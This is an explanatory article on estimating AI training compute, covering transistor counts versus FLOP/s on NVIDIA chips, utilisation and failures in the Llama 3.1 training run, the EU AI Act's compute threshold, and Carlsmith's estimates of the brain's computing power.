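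The arithmetic itself accounts for only a small part of the 148,000 transistor-cycles per FLOP. A multiply-add unit with 20,000 transistors performs two FLOP per cycle, so it uses 10,000 transistor-cycles per FLOP. The other 138,000 come from the rest of the chip, including the caches, control circuits and idle units. If 10% of the transistors switch in a cycle, each FLOP involves about 15,000 switchings.

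The table shows that the ratio between transistor count and FLOP/s varies from chip to chip, so transistor counts are not a usable substitute for FLOP/s. The table's figures for the A100 and the PCIe version of the H100, a lower-power card for ordinary servers, come from NVIDIA's white paper, and the PCIe rate is preliminary. The B200's 16-bit rate is half its 8-bit rate.

| Chip and type of arithmetic | Transistors | Peak FLOP/s | FLOP/s per transistor |
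|---|---|---|---|
| A100, tensor cores, 16-bit | 54.2 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 5,800 |
| H100 SXM, tensor cores, 16-bit | 80 billion | 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 12,400 |
| H100 PCIe, tensor cores, 16-bit | 80 billion | 8.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10,000 |
| B200, tensor cores, 16-bit | 208 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 12,000 |
| H100 SXM, tensor cores, 8-bit | 80 billion | 2.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 24,700 |
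| H100 SXM, general-purpose circuits, 32-bit | 80 billion | 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 840 |

The H100 has about 1.5 times as many transistors as the A100, but its 16-bit rate is 3.2 times as high. The faster clock explains a factor of 1.3. Most of the remaining difference comes from the design of the tensor cores, which do twice as much work per processor block in each cycle. Scaling the A100's rate by the increases in transistor count and clock rate gives about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for the H100, which is 40% too low.

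The B200 has about as many FLOP/s per transistor as the H100, so this ratio does not rise with every generation. The PCIe version of the H100 has the same silicon design and transistor count as the other version, but only 114 active processor blocks and half the power limit.

The widest gap is within a single chip. The H100's tensor cores deliver about 30 times as many FLOP/s at 8 bits as its general-purpose circuits do at 32 bits. The chip has the same 80 billion transistors in both cases, and only the program and number format differ.

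Even two formats with the same number of bits can need very different circuits. According to *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023), a multiply-add unit for one common 8-bit floating-point format needs 183% more gates than a unit for 8-bit whole numbers if the floating-point unit keeps its running total at 32 bits, and 53% more if it keeps the total at 16 bits. The H100 nevertheless has the same peak rate for both kinds of number. A transistor count cannot show which kind a chip is processing or how precise the result is.

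### The transistors that the usual count leaves out

The figure of 80 billion covers only the processor, not the transistors in the memory stacks beside it. This type of memory stores each bit in a cell with one transistor and one capacitor, which holds electric charge. Eighty gigabytes is 6.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits, so the memory has at least that many transistors, eight times as many as the processor.

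A count of all the transistors in the cluster would include them, which raises the total from 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Multiplying by the clock rate then gives 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> instead of 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The popular figure becomes nine times larger, although the cluster and its peak FLOP/s are the same. Counting the ordinary processors and network switches would raise it further.

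Including the memory also makes it even less sensible to multiply by the clock rate. The H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all of its main memory, so it can read each cell only about 40 times a second. Multiplying by 1.8 gigahertz treats each cell as if it switched 1.8 billion times a second.

A transistor count that leaves out memory is also a poor basis for comparison with a brain. Synapses both store information and help process signals, while an H100 stores most of a model's parameters in its main memory and does the arithmetic in its processor. Counting only the processor's transistors therefore omits most of the hardware that stores what the model has learned.

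### Counting the same thing twice

Some versions of the comparison start with FLOP/s and then multiply by the clock rate or the number of transistors, as if these were additional sources of computing power. They are already in the figure. A cluster's peak rate is:

FLOP/s = number of chips × operations per chip per cycle × cycles per second

The last factor is the clock rate. Transistors affect the middle factor because they form the circuits that carry out the operations. A chip with more multiply-add units performs more operations per cycle, so its data sheet lists more operations per second.

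Multiplying the example cluster's 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s by a clock speed of 1.8 gigahertz gives about 1.8 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations per second per second. That unit describes how quickly a computing rate is rising, and the cluster's rate is not rising. Multiplying by 80 billion transistors instead gives 7.9 × 10<sup>30</sup>, which has no useful meaning. The FLOP/s figure already reflects the chips' clock speed and transistors, so multiplying by either is like taking a bakery that makes 1,000 loaves an hour in ten ovens and concluding that it makes 10,000.

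Multiplying by the number of cores is also a mistake, because an H100's rated FLOP/s is already the total for its 528 tensor cores. A cluster's FLOP/s likewise includes all its chips, so only the rate of a single chip needs to be multiplied by the number of chips.

We can calculate the cluster's compute from its transistor count and clock rate, but only with a ratio derived from the H100's FLOP/s rating. Dividing the cluster's transistor-cycles by that ratio, 148,000, gives 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, which we could have calculated directly from the rating. For a chip with an unknown rating, we would have to use another chip's ratio, with errors like the 40% error between the A100 and H100.

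### What transistor counts are good for

Engineers can still use transistor counts to judge how far manufacturing has advanced. The A100 has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre and the H100 about 98 million. The two chips are almost the same size, so the H100 has room for about 50% more transistors. NVIDIA could use these for more arithmetic units, larger caches or other circuits.

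Transistor counts also help designers plan chips. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* estimates a chip's area and manufacturing cost by adding up the sizes of its known parts, using transistor counts for many of them. Its estimate of the A100's silicon area was within about 5% of the true value. Designers can use such estimates to compare chips before building them, but they need a separate simulation to find out how fast each would run.

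Researchers can also use transistor counts to study energy limits. Ho and colleagues started with a 4-bit multiplier of about 300 transistors and estimated how many switchings an operation would need in a highly efficient chip, allowing for a range of 30 to 3,000. They then added the energy for charging wires. Their central estimate is that chips of the present type could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of roughly five.

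## From a peak rate to the total compute of a training run

To get a model's training compute from a cluster's peak rate, we also need the utilisation and the length of the run:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Suppose the example cluster of 100,000 H100s trains a model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at a utilisation of 40%, meaning that it turns 40% of its 16-bit peak into useful arithmetic:

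100,000 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.40 × 7,776,000 = about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

At this pace the cluster passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a threshold in European law, in just under three days.

The utilisation and the peak rate must refer to the same number precision. A job that reaches 40% of the 16-bit peak reaches 20% of the 8-bit peak, so multiplying the 8-bit peak by 40% gives twice the true total.

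### Why chips fall short of their peak

The best-documented large run produced Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100s and published the details in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The table gives the utilisation at three points in the run.

| GPUs | Length of each text sequence (tokens) | FLOP/s per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
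| 8,192 | 8,192 | 4.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 4.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 3.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 38% |

Some of the loss comes from waiting for memory. An H100 can do about 295 16-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 tables takes two billion operations and moves about six megabytes, so the arithmetic and the data transfer each take roughly two microseconds. Adding the same two tables moves just as much data but takes only a million operations, so the arithmetic circuits sit idle almost the whole time. Training involves many steps like this addition between the large multiplications.

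Sending data between chips causes further delays. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of one H100. For most of the run, Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 chips in 16 servers. The eight chips in a server shared each multiplication, and each server held a different part of the model's 126 layers, which process the text one after another. With 16,384 chips, 128 copies worked on different text at the same time and combined their corrections after every step.

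The network between servers gave each chip only 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 inside a server. Meta therefore kept the heaviest traffic inside the servers. It also sent some of the other data ahead of time, while the chips were still calculating.

Dividing the layers among servers creates a pipeline, in which each server must wait for results from the one before it. To shorten the waits, Meta cut the text into small portions called micro-batches, so that several servers could work on different portions at once. The remaining idle time follows a simple formula:

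idle time / working time = (servers in the pipeline − 1) / (slices per server × micro-batches)

With 16 servers, one slice of the model on each and 16 micro-batches, the ratio is 15/16, so each server waits almost as long as it works. If each server instead holds eight thinner slices from different depths of the model, the first results reach the last server sooner. The ratio then falls to 15/128, or about 12%, but the servers have to exchange more messages.

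### Failures and restarts

All the chips work in step, so one broken GPU can stop the whole job. The software then restarts the job from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and the chips must repeat any work done since then.

Over 54 days of the Llama run, the job stopped 466 times, or once every 2.8 hours on average. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, mostly for maintenance and updates. GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the 419 unexpected stops, or 64%. Meta's paper gives this share as 58.7%, apparently because its table lists the 148 stops caused by faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the unexpected stops instead of 35.3%.

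Even so, the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so it lost less than 17 minutes per stop on average. Automatic recovery handled almost all of the stops, and only three needed significant manual work.

The utilisation figures in the table probably cover only the time the job was running. If so, the average over calendar time was closer to 37% than to 41%. If the example cluster's 40% utilisation also leaves out stoppages, the same correction would lower its total from 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> to about 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

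Some faults slow a job without stopping it. A single slow chip can hold up thousands of others, and Meta found that throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat. Chips can also produce wrong results without warning. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites an estimate by Google that this happened every week or two during the training of its Gemini models.

### Figures from other runs

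Early large runs could lose far more time. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), Meta's training run for OPT-175B was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks on only 992 GPUs, and failures wasted 56% of the total time.

More recent systems recover much faster. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteRobust, a system from ByteDance, kept 9,600 GPUs training productively for 97% of the time over three months. It also reports 38,236 obvious failures in that period, but this count probably covers many jobs, because if all the failures came from this one, the lost 3% would allow only about six seconds for each.

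The 97% is the share of time the job was making progress, not how close the chips came to their peak rate. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives 55.2% of peak for MegaScale, an earlier ByteDance system with 12,288 GPUs. Those GPUs were from the generation before the H100, and their lower peak is probably easier to approach.

Meta has since described training on more than 100,000 GPUs. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes the software Meta wrote to move data between chips for its Llama 4 models. In early tests, NVIDIA's standard software used about 10 gigabytes of each H100's memory, an eighth of the total, and some of the chip's processors to copy data. Meta's version sends most data directly from one chip's memory to another's. It shortened each training step by up to 12%. A 12% reduction would raise utilisation from 40% to about 45%.

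Restarts matter more on a cluster of 100,000 chips. If chips failed as often as in the Llama 3.1 run, a job on that many would stop unexpectedly about every half hour. But failure rates vary a lot. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs with 1,024 GPUs at Meta, which would imply a failure about every five minutes on 100,000.

With the standard software, setting up communication among 96,000 GPUs took more than four minutes. At one restart every half hour, the set-up alone would waste about 13% of the time. Meta's engineers made it as much as 11 times faster. They also divided the cluster into groups of about 4,000 GPUs, each with a complete copy of the model, so that the other groups can keep training when one fails. One fault then temporarily takes about 4% of the example cluster's capacity offline instead of all of it.

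Si and colleagues report their main results as improvements over the standard software, so we can't work out from them what share of its peak rate the cluster reached. The 40% for the example cluster is therefore based mainly on the 2024 run, and a figure between 35% and 50% would be just as defensible.

### Why twice the chips do less than twice the work

In each step, the cluster processes a batch of text and then updates the model's parameters. The easiest way to use more chips is to run more copies of the model in parallel, but all the copies have to split one batch.

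Developers can enlarge the batch, which makes the correction more precise because it is an average over all the text in the batch. But beyond a certain size, the added precision hardly reduces the number of steps the model needs, so most of the additional arithmetic is wasted.

Meta increased the batch from 4 million to 16 million tokens during the run and then kept it there. At that size, 8,192 chips gave each copy of the model 32 text sequences per step. Doubling the chips to 16,384 doubled the number of copies, so each got only 16. With fewer sequences to fill the pipeline, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, and the cluster did about 1.86 times as much work instead of twice as much.

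With 100,000 chips and the same batch size, Meta would have had about 780 copies of the model and fewer than three sequences for each copy. A pipeline of 16 servers processing three sequences can keep at most three servers busy at a time. Meta would have had to use larger batches or divide the model differently, for example by splitting each multiplication among more chips, which creates more traffic between chips.

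Distance also slows communication between chips. Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings. A message to a nearby rack takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, a message to another zone of the building takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Engineers can hide some of this delay by sending data while the chips calculate, but that gets harder as the steps get shorter.

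A step also takes a minimum amount of time, however many chips there are. In Llama 3.1 405B, the text has to pass through all 126 layers in order, the corrections have to be computed in reverse order, and the copies of the model have to combine those corrections before the next step can begin. The model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes more than 900,000 steps even at the largest batch size. On 16,384 chips, each of these steps took about six seconds. If every step had to take more than one second, the run would last at least 11 days on any number of chips. For the same reason, a million H100s probably could not complete the example cluster's 90-day run in nine days.

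### Counting from the model

The other way to estimate training compute starts from the model and needs no information about chips:

training compute = about 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does one multiply-add per parameter, or two FLOP. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four FLOP. The formula uses active parameters because some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of them:

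6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This matches the total that Meta reports. The chip-based formula gives about 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, nearly three quarters of that total, for 16,384 GPUs running at 4.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s each for 90% of 54 days. The two methods are compatible because the 54 days were only part of the run, which would have taken about 75 days at the same pace.

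The comparison is a weaker test than it looks, because Meta's utilisation figures already depend on the size of the model. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens the cluster processes per second by the FLOP the model needs per token, then dividing by the peak rate. If every input is correct, the two methods agree almost automatically. Comparing them can still reveal mistakes in a reported chip count, running time or number of tokens.

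The factor of 6 also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones in the text. In a standard model, this work increases the compute by a fraction roughly equal to the sequence length divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token). Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so the increase is about 4% for sequences of 8,192 tokens and about 67% for sequences of 131,072. Meta used the longer sequences for only about 800 billion tokens, so including this work would raise the total by less than 10%.

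### Reinforcement learning

Both methods work best when a model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material. It writes several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely.

Writing an answer takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and training on it takes another six. The model-based formula counts only the training. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. For each parameter and each token of an answer's length, writing the 100 answers takes 200 FLOP and training on the ten takes 60. The total is 260 FLOP, more than four times what the formula gives.

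Meta did something similar with Llama 3.1 after the main run, using a simpler method than reinforcement learning. The model typically generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta kept the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. An estimate based only on the number of tokens in the final training data would leave out the discarded answers.

The chip-based formula includes this work if the chip count and running time cover it, but utilisation is then hard to estimate. Generating tokens one at a time leaves most of a chip's arithmetic circuits idle, so utilisation is usually much lower than in ordinary training. Some chips may also finish short answers and sit idle while others complete long ones. Assuming 40% utilisation for the whole period could therefore overstate the total considerably.

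### The legal threshold and how to count towards it

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which models need the strictest supervision. If a general-purpose model takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and could pose a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, as part of its test for whether a model is general-purpose.

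An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which accompany these rules, explains how to estimate training compute. Developers may use either of the two methods above, or any other, if they judge the result to be accurate to within 30%. For the example cluster's 90-day run, a 30% margin covers any utilisation between 28% and 52%.

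In one example, the European Commission assumes 50% utilisation for a small model that used 370,000 hours of H100 time, and estimates 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Llama's 41% utilisation would give about 5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is within the margin. The annex allows the factor-of-6 formula only for large models, but practically every language model counts as large because the annex compares the number of parameters, instead of the width, with a twelfth of the sequence length.

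An operation counts the same at any precision, so a cluster running at 40% of its 8-bit peak reaches the threshold in half the time it would need at 40% of its 16-bit peak.

For the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes |
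| Generating private training data, including samples that the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model without improving it | No |
| Experiments that contribute only through what the staff learn | No |
| Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate | No |
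| Training a separate scoring model | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name. Its rule on private training data seems to cover the answers a model writes during this kind of training, so all 100 answers in the example above would count. Training the model that scores those answers would not count.

The exception for imitation could matter a great deal, because a developer can spend far more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on a large model and then train a smaller one to reproduce its answers. The smaller model may acquire much of the larger model's ability, but the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total.

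Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the threshold amount of compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable models grows by a factor of four to five each year, so the threshold will cover more models each year unless the Commission changes it, which the Act allows. Erben and colleagues recommend using such thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a particular level of ability. They warn that the link between training compute and ability has weakened, partly because newer models do more of their computing while answering questions.

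The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it kept the original timetable for the duties on general-purpose models.

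## How much computing power would match a human brain

To compare a cluster with a brain in FLOP/s, we need a figure for the brain. Published figures run from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup>, largely because they describe different things. Some are for what the brain physically does, some for what a computer would need to simulate it, and others for what a computer would need to do the same tasks.

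The brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, so its computing power can't be measured directly in FLOP/s. Scientists can count spikes and chemical releases, but to convert them into FLOP they have to decide how many operations each one equals.

The number of FLOP in a simulation depends on how much detail the programmer includes, and it can be far higher than the tasks require. For example, an H100 has 148,000 transistors for each operation it performs in a clock cycle, so a program that simulated the chip by updating every transistor once per cycle would need at least 148,000 operations to reproduce a single FLOP. Someone who only wants the results can do the arithmetic directly.

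A claim that a cluster can out-think a person is only about what it can write, plan or solve, so comparisons of ability don't depend on whether the machine copies the brain's chemistry.

### Four ways to make the estimate

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to answer the question about tasks. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task that a brain can do, such as writing a program from a description or reviewing a scientific paper.

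Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would replace the steel, and that many should be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. His figures are likewise amounts that should be enough, not minimums, and he does not claim that any of them is "equivalent" to a brain. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

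He used four methods, whose results he also set out in a shorter article, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020):

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between brain cells | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Functional | An early estimate for the retina | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Functional | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |
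| Functional | Neural networks that recognise images | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Limit | The brain's power use and the physics of erasing bits | At most 10<sup>19</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Communication | Traffic between neurons | 10<sup>14</sup> or less, or 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

### Counting signals at synapses

The mechanistic method carries the most weight in Carlsmith's conclusion. A process inside a cell can affect how the brain performs a task only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to others. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out much of the cell's chemistry. Most of the signals are spikes arriving at synapses, which gives a simple formula:

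FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

With the lowest value for each factor, the result is:

10<sup>14</sup> × 0.1 × 1 = 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s

With the highest values, it is:

10<sup>15</sup> × 1 × 100 = 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

The estimate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second is based mainly on how much energy the brain has available for firing. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex have enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 if each spike is assumed to use unrealistically little energy. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Many of the experts Carlsmith spoke to assumed between 1 and 10. Recordings may have led them to overestimate the rate, because electrodes pick up active neurons more easily than silent ones.

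The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from the simplest view of a synapse, in which a spike just adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The addition does not have to be very precise. Bartol and colleagues found in 2015 that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

Real synapses are more complicated. The effect of a spike builds up and fades gradually, and a synapse sometimes fails to release its chemicals. Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate allows 40 FLOP per spike for the build-up and fading alone. The high figure of 100 covers this and leaves some room for other complications.

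The formula also assumes that a synapse needs no arithmetic while no spike is arriving. Some simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. At one update per millisecond, 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses need 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> updates per second, and each update may take several FLOP. Updating at fixed intervals can by itself raise an estimate a thousandfold or more.

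### When a neuron fires

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second or more, so this can take as much compute as the synapses do. The table gives the total for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, using figures that Carlsmith collected.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for the brain |
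|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 100 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Izhikevich's model, with two equations | 13 | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions | 120 | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Deep neural network trained to imitate a very detailed model | about 20 million | 1,000 | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more than the tasks require, and uses it for his upper estimate. Simpler models often predict spikes fairly well. In a 2012 review by Naud and Gerstner, these models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in one common type of cortical neuron. But the experimenters had injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, so the tests provide little evidence about any processing there.

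Dendrites are the largest source of uncertainty about firing. In a simple model, they act as wires that carry incoming signals to the cell body, which adds them up. Real dendrites can also combine signals on the way and produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from rats, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

There is a good argument that modeling dendrites adds little arithmetic. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites needs 1,000 FLOP to add them and perhaps 10 more to turn the sum into an output, or 1,010 in total. If the inputs are divided among ten dendritic branches, each branch adds 100 inputs and transforms the sum. The branches then take 1,100 FLOP and the cell body another 20, or 1,120 in total. Dendrites branch like a tree, so there cannot be more branches than inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11.

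Carlsmith points out a gap in this argument. Both models it compares do arithmetic at every time step, whereas his synapse figure counts arithmetic only when spikes arrive. If a program has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise that figure a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

The case for a much higher estimate comes from a 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained artificial neural networks to predict how a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron responds to its inputs. They needed a seven-layer network, which takes about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s for a single neuron. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

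This result shows that a neuron's response can be hard to predict, but not that the brain uses all that complexity. The researchers expected that a smaller network might work, and they were imitating a model of a neuron rather than a living cell. Carlsmith adds that something can take a powerful computer to predict without being a powerful computer itself, as a hurricane does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test: teaching a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits.

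### Learning and slower signals

People learn while they work, so the estimate has to include changes in the strength of synapses. Nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses. The method developers use to train artificial networks roughly doubles the compute a network needs when it is not learning, and three of the experts favoured a figure of about that size. Some more elaborate methods would need vastly more, but Carlsmith found no one who thought the brain used them.

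Energy use weakly supports a small factor. By Lennie's figures, more than half the energy of the cortex goes into ordinary signalling between neurons, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. Many of the changes involved in learning are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the small outgrowths that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks.

The brain has other signals too, such as hormones, gases that diffuse through the tissue, and the activity of cells other than neurons. These may well matter for thinking, but Carlsmith judges that they add little to the total because most are slower than spikes, less precisely aimed or less common. The range for the mechanistic method therefore stays at 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

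### Scaling up from a part of the brain

The functional method is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure the FLOP/s the computer uses to do it, and scale up to the whole brain. This doesn't require knowing what happens inside neurons.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind in 1988. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and assumed its job is to detect edges and motion. A computer could do this with about 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second. He scaled this figure up to 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain.

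Scaling up from the retina to the brain is very uncertain, because the brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. With that range, Moravec's starting figure gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. The retina also does more than he assumed. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object is going and signal when something expected fails to appear.

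More recent neural networks predict the retina's output better, but they would need about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s to cover a whole retina. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. The networks may use more computation than necessary, so this is weak evidence that the brain needs that much.

Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP to classify one picture. People can recognise about ten images per second, which would take the network 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. In his middle case, he multiplies this by 100 because people recognise images better than the network, which gives 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. He then assumes that recognising images occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and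 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Dividing by that share gives 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain.

He calls the factor of 100 and the share of 1% "very made-up", and other values give results from 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. The calculation is still a useful rough check, because only fairly extreme assumptions push the result far above the mechanistic range.

### Energy and communication

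The limit method estimates an upper bound on the brain's computing power. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules at body temperature. The brain's 20 watts can therefore power at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures per second. If each FLOP erased a single bit, the maximum FLOP/s would be the same number. The maximum falls to about 10<sup>21</sup> for 8-bit operations, and to about 10<sup>19</sup> for operations that erase as many bits as today's multiplier circuits do.

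The ceiling applies to a computer that does ordinary FLOP on 20 watts, and the brain may work differently. In theory, even a complicated calculation can erase very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more than these amounts, partly because several experts were confident of this and the other methods mostly give lower figures.

The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from the traffic between neurons, since computing power far beyond what the connections can supply with data would be of little use. Carlsmith reports two such estimates but did not check them. The computer scientist Paul Christiano thought the brain's communication looked no better than that of an NVIDIA V100, a GPU from 2017, which would suggest 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts estimated that 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>14</sup>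 signals cross the brain's connections each second, and that supercomputers have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each signal they can handle per second. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

### How sure the conclusion is

Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. This is about the peak 16-bit rate of one H100. He sees a less than 10% chance that matching it would take more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

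These probabilities are Carlsmith's judgement rather than the result of a formula. He says that experts have no consensus, and that the way he chose whom to interview may have favoured people who expect low figures. On the other hand, evolution had to build the brain from slow and noisy parts on a small energy budget, so a computer might be able to do the same tasks with less computation. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below his mechanistic range stronger than the reasons for going above it.

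A reader can fairly take from the report a central value of 10<sup>15</sup> and a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, though the true value may lie outside that range. Quoting 10<sup>15</sup> alone leaves out a possible hundredfold error in either direction.

### Why other estimates differ

Many older estimates use the same multiplication as the mechanistic method, with different inputs. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. In 2017, the physicist Max Tegmark assumed twice as many synapses but only one spike per second, and got 10<sup>15</sup>. Most of the gap comes from the firing rate, and Lennie's energy figures rule out 100 spikes per second. Estimates of this type range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. They do not confirm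 one another, because a flaw in the method would make all of them wrong.

The highest estimates are for simulating a brain. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take at different levels of detail: 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons, 10<sup>18</sup> for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10<sup>25</sup> for one that includes the cells' chemistry, and 10<sup>43</sup> for the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain simulation, most participants expected a faithful simulation to need between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s. The participants had a strong interest in detailed simulations, and nobody has shown that doing a brain's tasks requires one.

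In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2023) argues for a lower figure. He asks how much compute it would take to run a system as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, a few years after people learn how to build one. He estimates that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> spikes arrive at synapses per second and allows one FLOP for each. He then argues that a program using the brain's methods directly would need perhaps 100 times less compute than one that imitates neurons, though he doesn't derive that factor. He therefore regards 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit and gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card would be enough.

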